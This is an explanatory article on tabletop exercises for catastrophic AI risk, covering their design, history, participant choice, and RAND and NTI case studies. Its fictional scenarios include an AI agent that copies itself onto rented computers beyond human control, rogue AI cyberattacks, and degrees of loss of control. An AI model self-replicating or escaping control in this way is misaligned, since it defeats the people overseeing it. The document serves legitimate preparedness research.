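# Tabletop exercises for catastrophic AI risks: how they are designed, what they show and how they reach policy

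## What a tabletop exercise is and why it is used for AI risks

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion of a fictional crisis that unfolds in stages. Participants meet in person or by video call and talk through, but do not carry out, the actions they would take. They often play the role of an official or a company executive, while the organisers take notes. Governments have long used such exercises to prepare for epidemics, attacks and other emergencies. Since 2017, a few research groups have run them on advanced AI and addressed the resulting reports to policymakers.

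The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets out the standard American doctrine for exercises in *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). It classes tabletop exercises as "discussion-based", along with seminars, workshops and games. Drills and full-scale exercises, in which people respond in real time, are "operations-based". Under the doctrine, a tabletop exercise can have several aims, including understanding a problem, finding the weak points of a plan, and changing how participants see their plans and policies. When an exercise is meant to change minds, its results are harder to use as evidence.

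### An invented example

Suppose a finance ministry wants to know how it would cope with an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) that is out of human control in the payment system. Its staff write a *scenario*, which is the set of fictional events, actors and assumptions that organisers give participants. In this scenario, a retailer has put an AI agent in charge of its accounts, and the agent has begun to copy itself onto rented computers. The ministry invites ten people from the central bank, the national cyber agency, a cloud company and an AI developer.

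The session has two *turns*, stages in which participants receive new information and then discuss or decide. In the first turn, it is Tuesday morning and card payments have failed in three cities. The cloud company has traced some of the traffic to the agent but cannot explain the rest. The *facilitator*, who leads the discussion and presents each turn, asks what the group would do by noon. The central bank's official wants every machine that the retailer rents switched off, and assumes that the cyber agency can order it. The agency's official thinks that this requires a judge. The cloud company's lawyer says that the company would probably do it if someone senior asked. After twenty minutes, the group agrees to ask the company to switch off the machines.

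In this exercise, the facilitator decides on the spot whether asking works. This is *adjudication*, deciding what happens in the fictional world as a result of participants' actions. The machines at home shut down, but copies abroad keep running. The second turn opens on Thursday with payments restored in two cities and an angry call from a neighbouring government. At the end, the facilitator takes the group back to a year before the crisis and asks what could have prevented or softened it, which organisers call *backcasting*. Several people want a *playbook*, a response plan prepared in advance, that names who may order a shutdown. A month later, the ministry publishes an *after-action report*, a written account of the discussion and the ministry's conclusions. Repeating the session with ten other people would be a second *run* of the same exercise.

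The ministry learned from the exercise that three institutions each had a different belief about who could order a shutdown. That is a fact about real people, and a lawyer could check their beliefs against the statute the next morning. The exercise is not evidence that AI agents are likely to copy themselves onto rented computers, because the ministry's own staff wrote that into the scenario. It is also not evidence that copies abroad would survive, because the facilitator made that up in a few seconds.

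Some exercises need much more of this improvising than others. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* describes a basic tabletop exercise in which the group works through a list of problems in a fixed scenario. In a more advanced one, new messages alter the scenario and the story incorporates the players' decisions.

### Neighbouring methods

People use the terms "game" and "tabletop exercise" inconsistently. FEMA reserves "game" for structured play with rules, often between competing teams. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) calls the game Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise, although it has both rules and competing teams. In public health, *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* notes considerable variation in how practitioners design and run these exercises. Readers therefore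 need to check what the organisers did before relying on the label.

Tabletop exercises do differ clearly from several other methods. A full-scale wargame runs for days, sometimes for more than a week, takes months or even a year to plan, and needs many more facilitators, note-takers and adjudicators. A written scenario has no participants, so its author decides how everybody reacts. A Delphi process surveys experts anonymously in repeated rounds, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did with 272 of them, and measures their judgements instead of observing how they deal with a crisis. A forecast attaches a probability to an event. RAND (2025), the American policy research organisation, asks trained forecasters for these on its crowdsourcing platform. Red-teaming probes a real system for weaknesses; with AI models, it often means finding out what the model can do,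 according to Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. A capability evaluation measures a real model's performance on set tasks, whereas the dangerous AI in a tabletop exercise is usually fictional and described in a few paragraphs.

### What an exercise can be for

The most useful classification of policy games comes from a 2020 study by Bartels, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. It has four types.

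*System exploration* games, such as the ministry's session, draw out how experts understand a policy problem and how they think it may evolve. *Alternative conditions* games compare decisions made in different circumstances. For example, the ministry could tell only some groups at the start that an AI agent is responsible, then compare the groups' choices. *Innovation* games are used to find options that break with the status quo. *Evaluation* games test participants' actions against a standard, such as a treaty requirement to notify the neighbouring government within an hour.

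Tabletop exercises are also used for training and persuasion. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching tool, meant both to explore possible AI futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. Similarly, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security staged Clade X, a pandemic exercise, in Washington in May 2018 before almost 150 invited guests and a livestream audience. The center said it wanted to educate senior leaders and the public, unlike exercises that test one organisation's protocols. Eric Toner, a senior scholar at the center, told the medical news outlet Contagion that the center's exercises are "primarily educational tools" (*Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*). The exercises are meant to show leaders that a severe pandemic can disrupt a country as badly as a national security crisis.

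An exercise built for one purpose is weak evidence for another because organisers choose what to fix in advance and what to leave open to suit the original purpose. An exercise meant to teach people that a pandemic can wreck an economy has to include one that does. The economic damage is then an input to the exercise, however convincing it felt to participants. Intelligence Rising has a milder form of this problem. Its rules set states and technology companies racing towards advanced AI, and one of the recurring patterns its facilitators report is a race between technology companies. The facilitators acknowledge that they helped to design the game, that they run it, and that they push its story in particular directions. Players' attempts to get out of the race are less scripted, though the same facilitators decide whether they work.

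New options that come out of an exercise need the same suspicion. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes a RAND exercise on cyberattacks against the United States. The organisers introduced the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure" that would keep the country functioning under attack. Participants found it very attractive, and the study recommends assessing its feasibility. Their enthusiasm is some evidence for the proposal, since informed people still liked it after an afternoon's discussion, but it doesn't show that a group facing the crisis would have come up with the idea.

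That study also illustrates the difference between training and risk assessment. It reports that the more time people spent on the subject, its authors included, the more hard problems they saw that nobody had solved. That is a success for a teaching exercise but poor evidence about the size of the threat, because several hours in a vivid fictional attack could have this effect whether the real danger was large or small.

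Comparing conditions and finding new options also require conflicting designs. Groups must face the same events for a comparison, but they need the freedom to change events in unexpected ways if they are to find new ideas. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, faced this conflict when they planned RAND's exercises on nuclear proliferation. They considered a two-sided game, with one team as the United States and another as a new nuclear power, and rejected it partly because each game might develop differently, which would prevent them from comparing the participants' strategies.

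A recent AI exercise shows how easily readers can mistake one purpose for another. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a RAND scenario in which a huge cyberattack turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. All four groups played the same scenario, so this is not the result of an alternative conditions game, although it sounds like one. Such a game would assign one culprit to some groups and another to the rest, and the finding is a good reason to run it. RAND's team says it will judge which policies are best only after a sufficiently large number of runs.

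It is sound practice to settle the question an exercise will address first. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* tells sponsors that broad questions tend to produce topics for further analysis, while focused ones tend to produce more specific hypotheses. Either result still needs testing by other means.

### Where the method comes from

Military planners were running wargames of nuclear catastrophes by the 1960s. In the same decade Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, pioneered scenario analysis, in which decision-makers prepare for futures that are plausible but not necessarily likely. Royal Dutch Shell's use of scenarios around the 1973 oil crisis made the technique famous in business. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, an open literature on scenario planning then developed, while much of the knowledge about wargames stayed inside military universities and think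 tanks.

In RAND's "Day After" exercises of the early 1990s, participants played advisers to the US president in a nuclear crisis. Millot and colleagues recruited more than 200 people from government agencies, Congress, the armed forces, research organisations and the press, and had them work in teams of six to twelve. Each team started with "The Day Of", when something critical changed in the nuclear status quo, and then moved to "The Day After", when somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The last step, "The Day Before", was effectively backcasting. It was set months or years earlier, and the team had to say which policies would make such a crisis less likely or less damaging. Each step ended with a decision memo to the president.

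Millot and colleagues' reasons for choosing an exercise still apply. A literature review would have covered only the small part of the policy community that publishes. Interviews would have taken too long. A questionnaire's results would have depended on its wording, and without a random sample its percentages would have looked more precise than they were. Millot and colleagues didn't claim statistical relevance for their exercise either, only that it had found the main schools of thought in Washington. That claim was fairly safe because their participants came from the community that would conduct the debate. An AI exercise with participants from a single capital has a weaker case, because companies and other governments would make many of the important decisions.

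In 1995 RAND applied the method to cyberattacks, then a new subject that few policymakers understood. Between January and June, Molander and colleagues ran the exercise six times with senior officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries, revising it as they went. It is the closest precedent for today's AI exercises.

Tabletop exercises have also been used to prepare for pandemics. In Dark Winter (2001) and Atlantic Storm (2005), prominent figures such as the former secretary of state Madeleine Albright found that federal and state leaders fought over power while the epidemic spread and vaccine stocks ran out, according to the History News Network. Clade X followed in 2018, Event 201 in 2019 and Catastrophic Contagion in 2022. Governments also ran their own exercises, usually with a narrower purpose. Germany used LÜKEX 07 to train crisis managers across its states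 and departments. Britain used Exercise Cygnus in 2016 to test its preparedness and reported gaps, according to *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime*.

The AI exercises began in July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, tried out an unstructured role-play about AI strategy. It became the tabletop version of Intelligence Rising in 2019. In 2023 a workshop run by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, proposed tabletop exercises as a way for rival states to learn each other's emergency procedures. RAND returned to its own method for Day After AGI, a series about artificial general intelligence, which on one common definition means AI that matches people at every intellectual task. Girven, who works on the series, has counted 52 runs across nine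 scenarios.

### Why organisers choose it for AI

The main reason to use tabletop exercises for AI risks is that AI catastrophes have no track record. An analyst estimating the chance of a flood can start with the river's history. For AI, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that scenarios have grown more sophisticated, while methods for giving them probabilities or comparing their importance remain limited. Experts disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers. Tabletop exercises don't fill that gap, but they can be run without probabilities. Girven describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Participants consider what they would need to know if a scenario happened, and what they would wish they had built.

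Smith and colleagues also argue for exercises on political grounds. They expect US policy on artificial general intelligence to develop mainly through crises, and only secondarily through rules made beforehand, because the technology's effects could be so large and their form is so uncertain. If so, officials should rehearse the crises. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a forecast of how governments behave, which no exercise tests. Someone who thinks legislatures can act in time might prefer to have the same experts work on legislation.

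Tabletop exercises are also used because they are quick to run. AI capabilities change quickly, and a wargame that takes a year to plan risks describing systems that are out of date before anybody plays it. The Day After AGI exercises take two hours and need no preparation from participants, so organisers can run them often and with varied groups. Organisers can also rewrite the scenario between runs, as RAND did in 1995, but this makes the runs harder to compare. If the sixth group behaves differently from the first, the cause may be the participants or the new text.

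Tabletop exercises are also useful because responding to an AI incident would involve many institutions. In the 1995 cyberattack exercises, participants widely agreed that the federal government first had to settle who was in charge. Thirty years later, participants in RAND's rogue-AI scenario noted that AI talent is concentrated in private companies, and that a government might need those companies' help to analyse the AI behind an attack. The government would also depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about what the AI was doing. No single expert knows how all these institutions would work together. Separate interviews with the ministry's ten guests might have produced several confident answers about who can order a shutdown, and would have left the central bank's official still believing that the cyber agency could.

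## Writing the scenario

Participants in a tabletop exercise know only what the organisers tell them about the crisis, so the organisers' choices in writing the scenario rule out some discussions and make others almost certain. The finance ministry's staff, for example, had to decide what the retailer's AI agent could do, how it got onto rented computers, when the crisis happened and which of these facts the group would hear first.

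### Where candidate scenarios come from

AI developers have already done some of the work of writing a scenario. Many publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, reports that most of these frameworks describe structured exercises for finding extreme risks. The exercises usually rely on threat modelling, a method security specialists developed to anticipate how an attacker might cause harm. AI developers use it to work out how a model could lead to a severe outcome.

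Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes workshops with the company's own experts and, where relevant, outside ones. Participants first name a catastrophic outcome that Meta must try to prevent. They then map out threat scenarios, which are causal pathways that might be enough to produce that outcome, and list the abilities a model would need to contribute to each. Meta's staff design tests of real models around those abilities. Meta says it has to involve government officials for some kinds of risk because of their specific knowledge.

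Meta keeps an outcome only if it meets four criteria. Experts must be able to trace a causal pathway to it and simulate some of that pathway. The harm must be very large. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. The outcome must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about today, on that scale or at that cost, without general-purpose AI. The "net new" test is useful for scenario authors because they have to say what the AI adds. The other criteria suit a company that has to test a model, but an exercise can be less strict. A harm that builds up over ten years would fail Meta's criteria, but officials could still usefully discuss it.

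Organisers who take all their scenarios from these frameworks will miss the risks the frameworks leave out. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers' documents. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because the companies concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks. The scores measure only written commitments, so the workshops may cover a wider range of risks.

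*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes two techniques that organisers can use to write their own scenarios. In scenario analysis, the group reasons forwards from a few driving forces, combining them in every consistent way and writing a story for each combination. The ministry might choose how many retailers use AI agents and whether any agency has the power to shut them down as its forces, which gives four scenarios if each has two settings. In the fishbone method, the group works backwards from an unwanted event. It puts the event at the head of a diagram, draws categories of cause as the bones, and keeps asking "why?" until the answers stop being useful. For the failed card payments, the group might find that the cloud company's warnings went to the retailer's accounts department, where nobody read them.

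A fishbone diagram cannot show feedback loops, so it is a poor tool for analysing a race between companies. Koessler and Schuett note that there is little evidence that scenario analysis produces scenarios that come true.

Designers can also use ready-made scenarios. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected 12 scenarios from the literature in which people lose control of AI. They sorted the scenarios by severity and by how hard the harm would be to interrupt, then proposed three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. A bounded case gives a tabletop group the most to do, because officials may not need to meet over a deviation, and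 with extinction the group could only work backwards from the outcome to how it came about.

Other collections were written for governments. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held with the country's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. The Centre for Future Generations designed its reference scenarios on advanced AI mainly for policymakers.

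### From an AI capability to a catastrophe

A scenario needs a more precise starting point than "powerful AI". The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes capability thresholds, specific abilities that could pose unacceptable risks in a given threat scenario if left unmitigated. The author of an exercise scenario should likewise state who is using the AI system and what that person could do with and without it. The difference is the *uplift*. The author should also write down what the AI cannot do. If the ministry's scenario doesn't specify whether the agent can break into a bank, the facilitator will have to decide in the middle of the session.

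The author then writes the causal chain. In the ministry's case, the agent controls the retailer's accounts, uses the money to rent computers, copies itself onto them and floods the payment network with traffic. Each link should be a claim that somebody could dispute. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests disputing them by asking "what if?" about each optimistic assumption, and by asking whether the fictional world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone in it has already taken the actions that best serve their interests. The ministry's scenario may fail the equilibrium test. A cloud company that saw strange traffic from one customer would have good reasons to cut that customer off before Tuesday morning, so the author has to explain why it didn't.

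The scenario's date determines which laws, institutions and officials participants can draw on. If the crisis is a few months away, they can answer from what they know about their own organisations. A date ten years away allows for far more capable AI, but participants then have to guess about the law and the government as well as the technology. Koessler and Schuett recommend a spread of timeframes, from the next few months to several years. An exercise that checks an existing plan needs a near date. One that explores more advanced AI may work better if it specifies a level of capability and leaves the date vague. RAND does something close to this in its Day After AGI series, where each scenario is both an acute crisis and a signpost of AI progress.

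Setting a scenario in the near future can also feed disinformation if a similar event then happens. In March 2021, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit working on nuclear and biological dangers, ran an exercise about an engineered strain of monkeypox. Its fictional start date roughly matched the start of the real 2022 outbreak, and disinformation about the exercise spread on social media. NTI had to explain that it had picked monkeypox from several options suggested by expert advisers, partly because it differed from the virus that causes COVID-19.

 

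Fact-checkers at a Hong Kong university also had to point out that the exercise was not a prediction (HKBU Fact Check, 2022). People would have been less likely to mistake it for one if the scenario had used an invented disease.

The author then decides what participants learn in each turn. If the ministry had announced at the start that an AI agent had caused the failed payments, nobody would have discussed how to identify the cause. Many organisers also simplify how information reaches people. Relias Media's *Bioterror tips for running a tabletop* lists the ground rules of an exercise in Columbus, Ohio, where all players received information at the same time. This keeps the discussion moving, but in a real crisis the cloud company would know things hours before the central bank. The same rules stated that the scenario was plausible. If players agree to that at the start, their later judgement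 that it was plausible is weaker evidence.

Finally, a specialist from the relevant field should check each link. An epidemiologist can judge how a disease spreads but may not know how much an AI system helps an attacker. Somebody also has to check how the links fit together. Pandora Report's *Biodefense Goes Local, H5N1 Hits Mink Farms, and AI Reshapes Bioweapons Risk* (2026) summarises work by the scholar Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that assessments of AI-driven biological threats often overestimate how far AI lowers the barriers. She thinks they also underestimate tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice, and the difficulty of integrating the stages of development. Organisers should ask each specialist for the weakest link and record any disagreement.

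### The NTI exercise in Munich

NTI's exercise at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 shows how these decisions work in practice. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes it in unusual detail. The 14 participants included the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, the chief executive of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, the director of a German military microbiology institute and two AI policy specialists from Chinese organisations. Ernest Moniz of NTI and Wolfgang Ischinger of the conference's foundation co-chaired the exercise. None of the listed participants worked for a developer of leading general-purpose AI models.

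In the scenario, an extremist group in the fictional country of Ankovia poses as a biotechnology startup. It uses AI biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data, to help engineer a virus, and then releases it. The exercise had three turns:

| Turn | Fictional date | Cases | Deaths | What participants learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | The virus is in 13 countries and shows signs of engineering |
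| 2 | 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | Investigators identify the group and confirm that it used AI tools |
| 3 | 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | Vaccine distribution begins and an international inquiry forms |

In the third turn, participants acted as members of the inquiry and rated policies for preventing another such attack.

This design suits a discussion of prevention. AI design tools and their lack of safeguards were on the agenda in the first turn, before investigators in the story had confirmed that the tools had been used. Participants therefore had little reason to argue about the cause, unlike the groups in RAND's rogue-AI scenario. The story also skips a year between the second and third turns, when governments would have made most of their decisions about containment. The exercise can't show how leaders would handle such a pandemic, and nothing in the published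 design let participants change the death toll.

The scenario is least specific about uplift. The extremist group is well funded and includes trained microbiologists and virologists, but the published scenario doesn't describe what they could have done without AI, so it is unclear whether the attack would pass Meta's "net new" test. Participants disagreed about how much AI changes. Some argued that attackers would still struggle to obtain materials and equipment, and to gain the hands-on skill to use them.

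### Assumptions and results in the NTI model

The case and death counts come from a model by Ryan Ritterson and Audrey Cerles of the consulting firm Deloitte. It divides the population into compartments, such as susceptible, infectious, recovered and dead, and uses equations to calculate how many people move between them. The appendix gives either a source or the word "Scenario" for each parameter. Other exercises should do the same, because it lets readers see which numbers the organisers chose.

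The model starts after infections have reached countries around the world, so it covers only the last part of the causal chain, from outbreak to deaths. It is not evidence that AI could help someone start the outbreak.

These are the inputs that matter most:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People infected by each case at the start | 2.4 | Outbreaks of a related natural virus |
| Cut in transmission from control measures | 40%, from day 30 | COVID-19 |
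| Infections that become severe | 10% | Scenario |
| Severe patients who seek treatment | 90% | Scenario |
| Severe patients who survive on a ventilator | 95% | Medical studies |
| Severe patients who survive without one | 0% | Scenario |
| Start of vaccination | Day 400 | Scenario |

Even the inputs with a source are borrowed from other diseases, since nobody can measure a fictional virus.

The death toll depends above all on the 10% rate of severe disease, which means that 85.7 million of the 856.8 million cases are severe. If nobody gets a ventilator, all 85.7 million die. If everyone who seeks a ventilator gets one, the 8.6 million who never seek treatment die, along with 5% of the other 77.1 million, for a total of about 12.4 million. Deaths therefore fall between about 12 million and 86 million, whatever happens in the hospitals. With the same number of cases, a severe rate of 5% would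 halve both bounds, to about 6 million and 43 million.

The 10% rate is a strong assumption. Severance and colleagues put it at roughly 200 to 400 times the rate of respiratory failure from polio. At polio's rate, the same 857 million cases would cause fewer than half a million deaths.

These bounds are approximate for the date the scenario ends, because many infected people have not yet recovered or died. The model has about 658,000 ventilators, and each patient needs one for 28 days, so over 400 days they could treat at most 9.4 million people. That is far too few to explain why 60 million people have died rather than 86 million. Most of the difference must be people who are still ill, which is consistent with deaths still rising in the scenario.

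The number of cases depends on a different assumption, that control measures cut transmission by 40%. Each infected person initially infects 2.4 others, and the measures reduce this to 1.44. The outbreak keeps growing because the number is still above 1. It would shrink only if the cut exceeded about 58% (1 − 1/2.4). The organisers took 40% from experience with COVID-19, but people might keep apart more strictly if a disease paralysed one in ten of those infected. If the organisers had assumed 60%, the measures would have brought the outbreak under control.

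Vaccination has almost no effect on the totals because it starts only as the scenario ends. At the model's rate of 4 million single doses a day, it would also take more than five years to reach all 7.9 billion people.

The ventilator shortage is a more robust result than the death toll. Even if only 2% of infections became severe, about 15 million people would seek a ventilator, more than the 9.4 million the model's hospitals could treat. A planner could reasonably take the shortage seriously while ignoring the death toll of 60 million. Reporting that toll as 60,206,021 makes it look like a measurement, and "about 60 million, if 10% of infections are severe" would be more honest.

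### One worst case or several scenarios

NTI's earlier exercises were on a similar or larger scale. Its 2020 scenario ended with more than 2 billion cases and 50 million deaths, and its 2021 monkeypox scenario with more than 3 billion cases and 270 million deaths. Worst-case scenarios get leaders' attention and strain every part of a system. They also tend to skip the stage at which a good decision could have kept the crisis small, so a group that hears about 857 million cases has no reason to discuss whether quarantining one city would have worked.

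Some organisers have deliberately moved away from ever more dire human pandemics. The Trench's *Third tabletop exercise on emergency assistance in case of biological weapon use* describes an exercise in Geneva about anthrax outbreaks that mostly affected herd animals but also caused multiple human casualties. The treaty under discussion covers attacks on animals and plants as well as people.

Relying on a single scenario also risks preparing people for that scenario alone. Britain's Exercise Cygnus used an influenza pandemic, and the lessons published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) include a need to understand how the public would react to a "reasonable worst case" of influenza. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, later said that the plans in place were for a flu pandemic, according to Cygnus Reports' *Seven reports*. A second scenario helps only if somebody acts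 on its lessons. Britain had also held a coronavirus exercise, Alice, in 2016, but planners ignored its recommendations, according to the same site.

Britain used a single disease again in Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025, this time a new enterovirus from a fictional island. The government told the UK Parliament that it would apply the lessons to a range of diseases. The exercise had three main days, one each for the emergence, containment and mitigation of the pandemic, so participants faced the stage that the Munich scenario skipped. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reported that officials also planned to use feedback from a smaller tabletop exercise, Solaris, to help design the scenario. Designers can use a small trial to find mistakes with little effort before hundreds of people spend a day on them.

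Organisers with enough time can run several scenarios, as RAND did when it ran nine. It takes less work to keep the same story and vary one important assumption, such as the rate of severe disease. If there is time for only one session, the facilitator can ask at the end which recommendations would still make sense if the outbreak had been a hundredth of the size.

### Film or plain text

NTI presented the Munich scenario partly through films, including fictional news reports. The production company, Long Story Short, also helped shape the story. Johns Hopkins took a similar approach with Catastrophic Contagion. The Center for Health Security's *Tabletop Exercise* page credits media companies and states that the modelling inputs were fictional.

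A film gives a mixed group the same picture of the crisis within minutes, which helps when nobody has prepared. But it is expensive and hard to change. If a specialist finds a mistake after the first run, the organisers can correct a page of text that evening, but they may have to leave the mistake in a film. Vivid scenes can also make an event seem more likely than it is. Film suits an exercise meant to get leaders' attention, while plain text is better for testing a plan or comparing groups. In either case, the specialists who checked the causal chain should see the final version, because a change that improves the drama can mean that one event no longer leads to the next.

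### Keeping dangerous details out

The more carefully specialists check a scenario about an attack, the closer it can come to a usable plan. This is an *information hazard*, a harm that could follow from publishing true or useful details. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) cites al-Qaeda's anthrax programme. The group's deputy leader started it in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications, but the planned attack never happened.

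Atanda and colleagues at RAND propose reviewing a research project at three points. Researchers answer a short set of questions before they submit the proposal and a longer set within eight weeks of starting, or by the project's midpoint if that comes sooner. They answer both sets again at the end, to catch unexpected hazards. Reviewers score probability and impact on five-point scales. Depending on the result, the team can publish freely, must leave out sensitive methods or data, or, in rare cases, has to stop.

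The final review is especially important for a tabletop exercise because participants can create a hazard that was not in the scenario. An expert who explains why an attack would fail and what would work instead may have improved the attack, and the note-taker will probably have written it down. Organisers should agree beforehand who may stop such a discussion and who will check the notes.

Most scenarios can leave out dangerous details without spoiling the discussion. Officials deciding whether to close an airport need to know how fast a disease spreads, not how it was made. Severance and colleagues name the types of AI tool that the extremists in their scenario used, but list only the tools' legitimate applications. Meta publishes its threat scenarios in outline, without the individual steps. A cyberattack scenario can refer to "a flaw in widely used software" instead of describing a real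 one.

The details that organisers withhold are often the ones that would show whether AI provides real uplift, so outsiders cannot check the link they have most reason to doubt. Organisers can let a few specialists examine a fuller version of the scenario in private, then publish who the specialists were, which links they checked and whether any of them disagreed.

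## Choosing the participants and running the turns

The finance ministry's ten guests influenced the result as much as the scenario did. If the cloud company had sent an engineer instead of a lawyer, the group might have learned exactly how long it takes to switch off a customer's machines, but not that the company would want the request to come from someone senior. The way the turns are run also matters, because somebody has to decide whether the request succeeds.

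### Whom to invite

Senior officials know how to advise a minister in a crisis, and they can change policy after the exercise. Their staff are more likely to know which statute applies and whom to call outside office hours. An exercise about a hard political choice needs senior officials, while one that checks a shutdown procedure needs the people who would carry it out.

Some organisers choose people for their influence. For *AGI × Animals Wargame*, held in Warsaw in September 2025, the organisers picked 19 leaders of the animal movement who might affect its direction, then gave them roles that matched their expertise. This is a sensible way to change a movement's strategy but a weaker basis for predicting what governments would do.

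Participants' professional fields affect which problems they notice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players of Intelligence Rising with technical backgrounds often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance and markets. Beliefs about AI matter as well. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which participants who thought that artificial general intelligence would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual processes. Organisers can ask everyone to write down such beliefs beforehand, which makes it easier to see whether the discussion changed them.

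Participants' nationalities limit what they can say from experience. When an American official describes how Beijing would react, the description is mainly evidence of what American officials expect. Those expectations would matter in a real crisis, but they may be wrong. The two Chinese specialists in NTI's Munich exercise could at least challenge such guesses.

People who play themselves reveal facts about their own organisations, such as the three conflicting beliefs within the ministry about who can order a shutdown, while people who play someone else reveal what they believe about that person. Role-play is still useful when a party cannot attend, as with a hostile government or an AI system. The Intelligence Rising briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, tell players to behave as their assigned actor might.

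Group size limits how much each person can contribute. If briefings take half an hour of a two-hour session, ten people have nine minutes each to speak and 16 people have less than six. Larger groups usually need to split into teams. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports tests of Intelligence Rising at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 people. Later games usually had 8 to 12 people, in teams of two or three.

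A single run can't separate the effect of the scenario from the quirks of the ten people who played it. Several runs help, though less than one might expect. Suppose that 47% of all possible groups would raise a certain point. Four groups chosen at random would all raise it about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so a point that comes up in all four runs could be one that most groups would miss. This calculation also assumes that groups are chosen at random, which organisers hardly ever do.

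### RAND's two-hour committee

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, 10 to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the national security advisor. Participants represent the interests of their assigned post but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. In some groups they speak from their own experience instead.

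The exercise has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the briefing describes a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and hit robots, drones, water and power systems. The facilitator then leads a discussion of objectives, options and likely consequences, and the group recommends a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the group hears another briefing, usually with worse news, and makes another recommendation. At the end, participants look back at their first response, and some groups also backcast.

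RAND normally sets the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead and tells participants to assume that technology and world politics have barely changed, apart from the developments described in the scenario. Robot Insurgency, first run in spring 2025, was set closer, in late 2025 or early 2026.

RAND also gives the group a set of possible actions, presented as the work of the committee's staff. This saves time, and real committees work in a similar way. But participants may endorse an option they would not have thought of, as in RAND's 1995 cyberattack exercises. Organisers who want new ideas could withhold the list for the first twenty minutes.

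Nobody plays China, a technology company or the rogue AI. The events of the second turn are also written in advance, so no recommendation made in the first turn can prevent them. The format is good for finding out what American officials and analysts would want to know, but it can't show whether their plans would still work once an opponent responded.

The four Robot Insurgency groups were very different from one another, as Smith and colleagues show:

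| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 were current or former officials. In the third group, nine of the 12 people advising the president were junior analysts. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth group, so its run is the best evidence of what officials think. However, Smith and colleagues usually report how many groups raised a point without saying which ones.

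RAND's team first looked for officials whose current or most recent office dealt substantially with AI policy. It then added agencies with national security work that artificial general intelligence might affect. More names came from invitees, RAND's AI policy experts and policymakers who had shown an interest in the subject. The officials who took part included former deputy secretaries and current staff from several departments. The team scheduled a run only when it was confident of getting at least ten people with varied professional backgrounds.

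This is a practical way to recruit busy people, but it favours those who already take advanced AI seriously. A real Principals Committee would include people who had never volunteered to discuss rogue AI, and they might take longer to believe the second briefing.

### What separate groups notice

RAND's groups discussed the crisis together from the start. *Exploring integrated advice and avian influenza knowledge gaps* (Overbosch, Waltz and colleagues, 2026) describes two Dutch exercises that kept different kinds of expert apart at first. Both used a fictional outbreak of bird flu that caused severe disease in children. Each lasted a full day, with 22 experts in April 2024 and 19 in May. Eleven people attended both.

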